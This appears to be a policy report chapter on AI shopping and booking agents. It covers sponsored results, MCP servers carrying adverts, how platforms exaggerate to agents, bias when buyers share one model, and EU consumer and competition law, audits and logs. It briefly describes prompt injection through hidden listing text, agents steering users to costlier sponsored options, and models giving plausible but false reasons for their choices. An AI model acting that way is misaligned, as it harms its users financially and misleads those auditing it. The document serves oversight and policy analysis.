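These models are now well over a year old, and newer evidence on position is more encouraging. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared five models with data on human shoppers across 7,000 sessions. The agents looked at more listings than people do, and a low rank did less to reduce a product's chance of being inspected. Position affected their choices mainly at low reasoning effort, a setting that limits how much a model works through a problem before it answers. This helps Niamh only if her agent uses a high setting, which costs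 more to run, so a company that offers a free agent has a reason to choose a low one.

Real shops have many other ways to influence an agent. *CAVEAT* (2026), a test of agents in shops whose interests differ from the buyer's, includes discount badges, reference prices and extras that the shop has already added to the order. If a shop adds a €9 warranty to an order for a €40 kettle, the agent can decline it only if it notices the addition.

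### Whom the agent works for

An agent can also favour a seller because of the instructions it is given. Wu and colleagues' travel assistants often recommended expensive sponsored flights after a company had encouraged them to. In *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, the travel blogger at View from the Wing objects that this shows only that models follow instructions, which is generally good for safety. That is a fair reading of the experiment, but a model that follows instructions protects Niamh only if the instructions are hers.

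An instruction may change how an agent treats sponsored options without mentioning sponsors. In *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* (2026), Wadi and Ma varied the party for whom a shopping agent acted. In *Ads for Agents* (2026), Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues reported that agents normally penalise sponsored options, but did so less when their instructions said they worked for a booking platform. This doesn't mean the agents preferred adverts. But a company could truthfully say that it had never told its agent to favour advertisers, and Niamh would still get different treatment from an agent that worked for her.

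In two experiments with 2,012 people, Salvi and colleagues compared a chatbot that actively promoted sponsored ebooks with ordinary sponsored places in search results. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) reports that people chose the sponsored books much more often with the chatbot. But chatbot users weren't detectably more willing than search users to swap their book for a dollar. If the sponsored book is about as good as the others, an author who didn't pay for promotion may lose more than the reader.

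### Adverts that only the agent reads

Agents often access outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Niamh's agent might use one MCP server to search for kettles and another to compare delivery times. Some MCP servers include adverts in their results.

Pouryousef and colleagues looked for such adverts in November 2026. They found 101,363 servers that anyone could query without logging in, read the servers' descriptions and sent test questions to tools that looked safe to use. Only 579 servers (0.57%) showed evidence of advertising, and 226 of those returned adverts in their answers. These figures don't measure the share of purchases affected, because a popular shopping service counts the same as a server that nobody uses. The survey also couldn't cover adverts behind a login.

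Most adverts with a clear source were affiliate links, which earn the server's operator a commission if someone buys. The operator may add such a link to a result it would have returned anyway. Paid items, which can change the agent's options, appeared on only nine servers.

Rewording a request about the same subject, usually by asking to buy the thing online instead of just naming it, changed the adverts about as much as changing the subject did. Disclosure stayed the same, and there was little of it. Of 6,499 adverts, 9.3% were explicitly labelled as sponsored, and another 42.2% had none of the five kinds of disclosure the researchers looked for, such as the advertiser's name. Almost two-thirds of the links hid their destination.

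Even a labelled advert may reach Niamh without its label. On a web page, she would see the label with the advert, but here it is a few words in the text the model reads, and the model can leave them out of its answer. Pouryousef and colleagues didn't measure how often that happens. Operators also have a reason not to label adverts, since Allouah and colleagues found that a sponsored tag makes an agent less likely to pick a product.

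### When platforms compete for an agent

An agent could also reduce a platform's power over what people see. Ann missed the apprenticeship advert because Meta's software didn't show it to her. An agent looking for work on her behalf could search employers' own websites, whether or not they had advertised to her.

Hong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *The User Asks, Platforms Compete*, simulated online shopping with language models playing the customer, the customer's agent and several competing platforms. They used Amazon reviews to find a product that each real customer had bought and rated highly. That product was among the options about a fifth of the time when the customer had to choose a platform first, and nearly nine-tenths of the time when the agent queried every platform.

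As the researchers added platforms, the right product was more likely to be among the options, but the agent was less likely to shortlist it and the customer was less likely to buy it. Exaggeration made purchases worse. A third of the platforms' offers had glowing descriptions that played down any faults, and these took 73–78% of the top places. When the agent kept a record of whether each platform's past claims had proved true, the exaggerated offers' share of top places fell to 36–41%, close to their share of all offers, and customers bought the right product more often. The "right" product is a rough measure, though, because a customer might have been equally happy with another one.

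Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, worked out when such a record leaves the user better off than staying with one platform. They score each product's true value to the user from 0 to 1 and describe a platform's claim as:

Claimed value = true value + λ × (1 − true value)

Here λ measures how much a platform exaggerates, from 0 for an honest platform to 1 for one that calls everything perfect. If every platform sets λ to 1 and the agent keeps no records, all the claims are identical, so the agent can only choose at random. No platform can win more customers if it alone becomes honest.

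An agent with records subtracts each platform's past exaggeration from that platform's next claim. In the simplest version, if a shop claims a kettle is worth 1 and it turns out to be worth 0.4, the agent takes 0.6 off that shop's next claim. But the agent finds out about the exaggeration only by buying the kettle, and it learns nothing about the shops it didn't use.

This can lower the value of the early purchases. Suppose Niamh's usual shop always sells her things worth 0.5. Her agent adds nine other shops. One sells things worth 1, the other eight sell things worth nothing, and all ten shops claim that theirs are worth 1. By Zheng and colleagues' formula, her first five purchases would be worth at most 0.3 each on average, so she would have done better to stay with her usual shop. Later purchases can make up for this once the agent has learned which shop to trust, but the number of purchases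 this takes grows in proportion to the number of shops.

Competition between platforms therefore helps most with things people buy often, provided that another platform has something better and the exaggeration is fairly consistent. It could work for Niamh's groceries but would be less useful for her electricity supply, since she might change supplier only once a year. In a simulation based on Amazon data, keeping records helped correct the exaggeration, but users still did worse on average than on their original platform.

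### Many buyers, one model

If many agents share a bias, it can greatly affect sellers even when it hardly matters to any one buyer. Suppose four equally good kettles each have a quarter of the market when people choose for themselves, and then half of all buyers start using agents. The table uses invented numbers to show each kettle's share of the whole market.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
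| Everyone chooses for themselves | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| All agents use one model, which picks A 40% of the time and each other kettle 20% | 32.5% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Agents are split equally among four models, each with the same size of bias towards a different kettle | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| All agents use one model, which always picks A | 62.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| An update makes that model always pick B | 12.5% | 62.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

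The agents in the second and third rows are equally biased, but with four models the biases cancel out. In the fourth row, the model might rate A only slightly higher than the others, but that decides every purchase because the model always picks the highest-rated kettle. No buyer gets a worse kettle in any of the rows, so checking individual purchases would reveal nothing wrong. But the makers of B, C and D have lost half their sales, and A's maker could suddenly lose most of its own if the model changes.

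Allouah and colleagues found that the shopping agents they tested often concentrated on a few products and ignored others entirely, and that updating a model could drastically change which products sold.

The danger is probably greatest for products that are nearly identical. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that models' brand preferences gave some brands almost total dominance when products were otherwise the same, but that any difference in quality removed this advantage. A new kettle maker might therefore need only a slightly better product, but a new maker of batteries or printer paper may have no difference in quality to offer.

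Advertisers face a similar risk when they all rely on Meta's predictions. If the electrical firm's advert doesn't reach Ann, she might still hear about an apprenticeship from another employer. But if Meta's models underestimate how many people like her would respond to such adverts, every employer that lets Meta choose its audience could miss her.

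## Which oversight tools carry over to AI agents

Suppose Niamh asks an AI agent to book her a flight from Dublin to Lisbon that costs less than €200 and lands before six in the evening. The agent reads 40 offers, three of them sponsored, and books a sponsored flight for €178 instead of an equally convenient one for €149. Niamh gets only a confirmation with the price and times, which meet her terms, so she sees no reason to complain.

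Booking a flight is a sensible task to delegate. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Spotify researchers, suggests that delegation works best when people can say in advance what they want, the result is easy to check and little is at stake. Booking a cheap nonstop flight fits these conditions much better than planning a honeymoon. But Niamh can check only whether the flight met her terms, not whether it was the best of the 40.

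### A label that only the agent reads

Disclosure works for an advert when the person it might influence can read the label. Here, only the agent reads the three sponsorship labels.

Busch (2026) points out in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* that disclosure rules were designed around the limits of human attention, which agents don't share. An agent could read the baggage terms of all 40 offers, which Niamh would never do. Long disclosures could therefore become more useful, provided the agent acts on them in her interest and tells her what she needs to know.

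One way to ensure this is to attach a standard, machine-readable sponsorship tag to each offer and require the agent to include it in Niamh's confirmation. The tag would need to show who paid whom and for what, because an airline might pay for a higher position, a commission on sales or a "best value" badge. Abdollahpouri and colleagues describe separating paid influence from real signs of quality in such data as an open problem. Badges matter most because the agents in the mock shop strongly favoured them. Since a sponsored label can put agents off, a rule would have to make the tags compulsory, and someone would have to check the untagged offers.

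The EU may soon require part of this. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices and add rules for digital markets. Its Article 26 covers software that makes contracts on a consumer's behalf. The law firm William Fry writes in *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (Legal 500, 2026) that if the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest with the seller, the agent would have to disclose this and ask the consumer to confirm. This would apply even if the consumer has told the agent to buy without asking.

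Niamh would therefore get a warning if the airline had paid the agent's provider. She might not get one if the airline had instead paid the flight-search site where the agent found the offer, because the provider would have received nothing. A tag that stayed with the offer would cover both cases.

The rule could also produce too many warnings. A provider that earns the same commission on all 40 flights has no reason to favour one, but its agent would still have to ask the user every time. People would probably learn to click through the requests, as they do with cookie banners. But a provider funded by subscriptions could let its agent book without interruption, which gives companies a commercial reason to avoid conflicts of interest.

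### Saying no to an agent

How useful an opt-out is depends on what people get instead. People who turn off a personalised feed still get a feed, though it may be dull, whereas if Niamh turns off the agent, she has to read the 40 offers herself.

Under Article 26, when she first used the agent, she would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, confirm only some based on criteria such as a maximum price, or let the agent act alone. She could change her mind at any time. Before asking for her approval, the agent would have to tell her the price and the seller's identity, according to Dolejš's article in the Czech trade press, *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*.

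A price limit protects Niamh from a very expensive flight but not from a biased choice. If she lets the agent book anything under €200, it can choose the €178 flight, or one for €199, unless a conflict of interest triggers the extra confirmation. Approving each booking would protect her better if the agent also showed the best unsponsored flight that met her terms. If she saw the €149 flight next to the €178 one, she could decide in a few seconds.

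Domínguez de Olazábal argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that the proposal leaves too much responsibility with users. The settings for agents are open to the same criticism, because Niamh must decide how far to trust the agent before seeing how it behaves.

Niamh could also switch to another agent, but she may lose what the old one has learned about her, such as that she hates early flights and always brings a suitcase. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that stops the largest platforms from abusing their position as gatekeepers, could help. Bostoen and Krämer (2025) explain in *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?* that it would guarantee data portability if the Commission designated the agent as a gatekeeper's service. Niamh could then take her history with her, as long as the new agent could interpret it.

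### The same trip, twice

External audits need comparable cases, like the paired adverts that researchers ran on Meta's platforms. An auditor can test an agent by making the same request twice with the same 40 offers, changing only whether three of them are sponsored.

Suppose an auditor does this 200 times and gets these results:

| What the agent booked | Pairs |
|---|---|
| One of the three flights both times | 25 |
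| One of the three only when they were sponsored | 24 |
| One of the three only when they weren't sponsored | 6 |
| Another flight both times | 145 |

The evidence comes from the 30 pairs where sponsorship coincided with a change. If sponsorship had no effect, those pairs would split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 would occur by chance only about once in 700 tries. This test is cleaner than the audits of Meta in one respect, because the auditor controls every competing offer, while nobody outside Meta could hold the rival bids in an auction constant.

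Memory makes the test harder to repeat. Bostoen and Krämer describe agents as having persistent memory and learning from experience, so on the second run the agent's memory might include the flight to Lisbon it found on the first. New accounts avoid this but have no history. A better method is to build up a realistic history, save it and restore the same copy before every run, but the provider has to allow this.

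The model may also change during the audit. The auditor can limit the effect by running both halves of each pair at the same time and recording the model's version. The result may still be out of date a month later, so the auditor would need to repeat the audit after every major update.

Also, if the provider favours airlines it has contracts with, a mock website with invented offers may never trigger that preference. The auditor would then need the provider to switch sponsorship off for a random sample of real requests. A regulator could require that. TikTok kept a similar control group for its own purposes.

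### A log of the rejected offers

Researchers who study feeds can ask for records that platforms already keep. For agents, the important record is the list of options the agent turned down, which a provider might not keep. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, add that only the company running an agent can read its tool calls, the requests it sends to outside services. They propose letting outsiders, including public bodies, read these calls. Abdollahpouri and colleagues similarly call for decision traces that auditors can follow, covering the recommendations an agent received, its intermediate reasoning and its actions.

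A summary of the log for Niamh's flight could be quite short:

| Offers | Of which sponsored | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 1 | Rejected for costing too much or landing too late |
| 7 | 0 | Met her terms but rejected; the cheapest was €149 |
| 1 | 1 | Met her terms but rejected |
| 1 | 1 | Booked for €178 |

This shows that Niamh could have paid €29 less, but not why she didn't. The agent could give a reason, such as the airline's punctuality, but a model can offer a plausible explanation that had nothing to do with its choice. The prices and payments are better evidence, especially across many bookings.

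Records of the offers an agent rejected would also make risk assessment more useful. A company that runs a feed can see patterns across millions of people that no single user would notice, and an agent's provider could do the same if it kept these records. Suppose an agent makes a million bookings, and in 200,000 of them it picks a sponsored flight that costs an average of €12 more than the cheapest suitable alternative. Travellers have paid €2.4 million extra in total, though hardly any of them would complain about €12. A regulator could check that figure against the logs, which it can't do with a risk rating like TikTok's "medium".

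A log of offers covers only those that reached the agent, so the log should also record which sites the agent searched and what queries it used. An auditor could then run the same queries on other sites.

Privacy is the most serious objection to keeping such records. Sun (2026), in *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents*, warns that an agent which gathers someone's history from many platforms creates unprecedented privacy risks. If Niamh needs to land before six because she has a hospital appointment, the log needs to include only the time limit, not the reason for it. The full version could stay on her device, and she could hand it over if she made a complaint. Researchers could work mainly with totals. Some risk would remain, since a few trips can be enough to identify a person. But deleting logs early would destroy evidence that Niamh doesn't yet know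 she needs.

Storing the logs would cost very little. At 500 bytes per offer, a booking with 40 offers takes up 20 kilobytes, so a million bookings would take up 20 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap phone. Securing the logs and answering requests for them would cost much more, which could be hard on small providers. Busch argues for proportionate rules that treat an agent needing approval at every step differently from one that acts alone. Lawmakers could also scale the rules to a provider's size, requiring every provider to keep a basic log but only the largest to open theirs to researchers.

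Companies could also object that logs would expose trade secrets. The log doesn't contain the model or its instructions, but a rival with enough logs might work out part of how the agent ranks flights. Limiting access to regulators and approved researchers would mostly prevent this. Airlines could keep the size of their commissions confidential, but not the fact that they had paid, because disclosure to Niamh depends on that fact.

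### Who answers for the booking

K.G.M. could sue Meta and Google because their own engineers built the features she blamed, but Niamh wouldn't know whom to sue because any of several failures could have led to the €178 flight.

| Why the agent picked the flight | Who could have prevented it | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's hidden instructions favoured sponsors | The provider | The instructions in use that day |
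| Hidden text in the listing told agents to choose it | The airline, or the site that carried the listing | The listing as the agent received it |
| The model had learned to prefer the airline's brand | The model's maker, or the provider that chose the model | Repeated tests of that version |
| Niamh never said she wanted the cheapest flight | Niamh, or the provider if the agent should have asked | Her request |

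Hidden text that manipulates a model is called prompt injection. Busch points out that EU law protects consumers from manipulative design but doesn't equally protect the agents acting for them. The new proposal might narrow this gap. It would ban online interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Tricking Niamh's agent arguably distorts her behaviour, but a court would have to agree.

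According to Busch, existing rules also give little guidance on how to divide losses between the consumer, the agent's provider and the seller. A practical solution would be to let Niamh claim from the provider first and leave the provider to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The provider has the logs and the contracts, while she may not know which company made the model. The drawback is that providers would sometimes pay for other companies' mistakes and might charge more as a result. But Busch warns that unclear liability gives consumers little reason to trust agents and providers little incentive to offer them.

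Finding the responsible company also requires knowing whose agent made the booking. Hogan Lovells' *AI agents under antitrust and consumer protection* describes the Commission's draft guidelines on Article 50 of the AI Act, which address part of this. Under the draft, an agent should disclose that it is an AI wherever it is likely to be dealing with a person, for example with a label at the top of an email or an identifier that others can verify. Niamh's agent would have to disclose this when it wrote to a hotel receptionist, but it might book the flight through the airline's software without dealing with a person. Even when an agent does disclose that it is an AI, that doesn't reveal who runs it.

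A more useful identifier would name the provider and the model's version, and prove that a real customer had authorised the agent. It wouldn't need to name Niamh until she bought something. An airline could use the identifier to block certain companies' agents or charge their customers more, so it would need to come with a rule against such discrimination.

### How much loyalty to require

Legal 500 describes the proposed rule on conflicts of interest as a duty of loyalty, meaning that an agent must put the person it represents first. In practice the rule is weaker, because the agent need only disclose the payment and ask Niamh, who may then approve the worse flight. A full duty of loyalty would stop the provider from steering her to the €178 flight for its own gain.

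Gamba and colleagues favour a duty of loyalty like the one US investment advisers owe their clients, and an affected person could invoke it. They also show how a company might get round it. EU rules required robo-advisers, which invest people's money automatically, to assess how much risk each customer could accept. The companies complied but kept their commercial freedom in how they designed the questionnaires and chose the default funds. Similarly, an AI agent choosing flights could search only the sites that paid its provider, then choose fairly among the 40 offers it found. The duty would therefore have to cover where the agent searches as well as what it chooses.

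None of these new duties is law yet. The European Parliament and the EU's national governments haven't taken positions on the Digital Fairness Act, and it would apply only 12 months after entering into force. The Commission could then impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover in certain cross-border cases. Article 26 excludes financial services, so it wouldn't cover an agent that steered a desperate person towards a payday loan. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, say careful study is still needed to determine whether the proposal gives enough protection to people who use agents.

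### What existing EU law covers

| Law | What it could do about Niamh's booking | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Make the agent disclose that it is an AI when it deals with people | This doesn't reveal who paid to influence its choice |
| DSA | Require risk assessments, audits and researcher access if the agent belongs to a designated service | Booking a flight may not count as search |
| DMA | Stop a gatekeeper's agent from ranking the gatekeeper's own flight service first | It is unclear which agents qualify, and the airlines that pay may be independent |
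| Consumer law | Ban misleading offers and require information before purchase | It assumes that a human is buying |

Italian authorities have disagreed about whether the DSA covers chatbots with a search function. In cases about DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI, the communications regulator thought it did, Hogan Lovells reports, but the competition authority disagreed because the search function was optional. The Commission's later decision to designate ChatGPT as a search engine supports the communications regulator's view, but it doesn't settle whether the duties still apply when an agent moves from searching to buying. Even if they do, a new agent with too few users in the EU would not be subject to the DSA's extra duties for large services.

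Bostoen and Krämer are more optimistic about the DMA, which they call "surprisingly ready" for agents. It already covers "virtual assistants", defined broadly enough to include software that handles requests and gives access to other services. A designated assistant couldn't favour its owner's services in its rankings. Bostoen and Krämer still recommend updating the definitions, partly because the law is designed for businesses that make their apps available through an assistant, whereas an agent may use an airline's website without the airline doing anything. Hogan Lovells reports that the Commission is considering whether to designate some AI services as virtual assistants or create a new category for them.

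Consumer law has a more basic problem, because consumers must explicitly acknowledge an obligation to pay, typically by clicking a clearly worded button. Busch says it's unresolved whether an agent can do this for them. He recommends "compliance by protocol", which means building duties such as disclosure and consent into the technical standards that agents and shops use to communicate. For example, the software could refuse any offer without a sponsorship tag. It couldn't verify that the tag was true, though, so audits would still be necessary.

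### Agents that users control

Agents could also reduce the need for some of this oversight by weakening platforms' power over what people see. Sun imagines an agent that runs on the user's side, works only for the user and compares offers from many platforms.

Platforms have little reason to help AI agents. Sun expects some to be reluctant to give agents direct access to their data, and warns that sellers may adjust their listings to fool an agent's checks. In August 2026 a US federal appeals court lifted a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won against Comet, Perplexity's shopping agent. On the evidence before it, the court held that the person directing the agent is the one accessing Amazon's systems under the main US anti-hacking law, according to Legal 500. The ruling makes it harder to treat such agents as intruders, but it doesn't require Amazon to help Comet.

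Gamba and colleagues studied earlier tools, including ad blockers, to find the conditions that let users keep this kind of control. Volunteers maintained public lists of adverts to block, and browser extensions applied them. In 2019 Google announced a redesign of how extensions work in its Chrome browser, citing security and speed. The redesign limited the rules that extensions could use, though it did not ban any ad blocker. The lists were as good as before, but Chrome could no longer run them in full, while the popular blocker uBlock Origin still worked fully on Firefox.

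From such cases, the researchers identify three conditions:

- People can observe what they need to know without the platform's cooperation.
- They have somewhere to run their tools that the platform doesn't control.
- They have a formal way to challenge the rules.

Flight prices mostly meet the first condition, because anyone can look them up. The second is met less fully. Niamh could run her own agent if she had the skill, but companies host most agents and decide which services they may contact. The third is met least. The Model Context Protocol, which many agents rely on, now belongs to a foundation whose governing board consists of companies such as Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Anyone can suggest technical changes, but organisations representing users have no formal standing and can't appeal against a decision. This complicates Busch's idea of compliance by protocol, because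 the companies that would gain most from a weak sponsorship tag could help design it.

When a service works well, people can fail to notice that they have lost control over it. Gamba and colleagues found that spam filters improved greatly as a few large email providers took over filtering, while outsiders lost most of their ability to question what counted as spam. Niamh might similarly get cheaper flights from an agent whose rules she cannot influence.

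Even a loyal agent would weaken some platforms much more than others. Sun argues that people can delegate a purchase but not the experience of watching or listening, so feeds will continue to serve humans directly. Clara could use an agent to hide weight-loss videos, but the agent would see only the videos TikTok had already selected.
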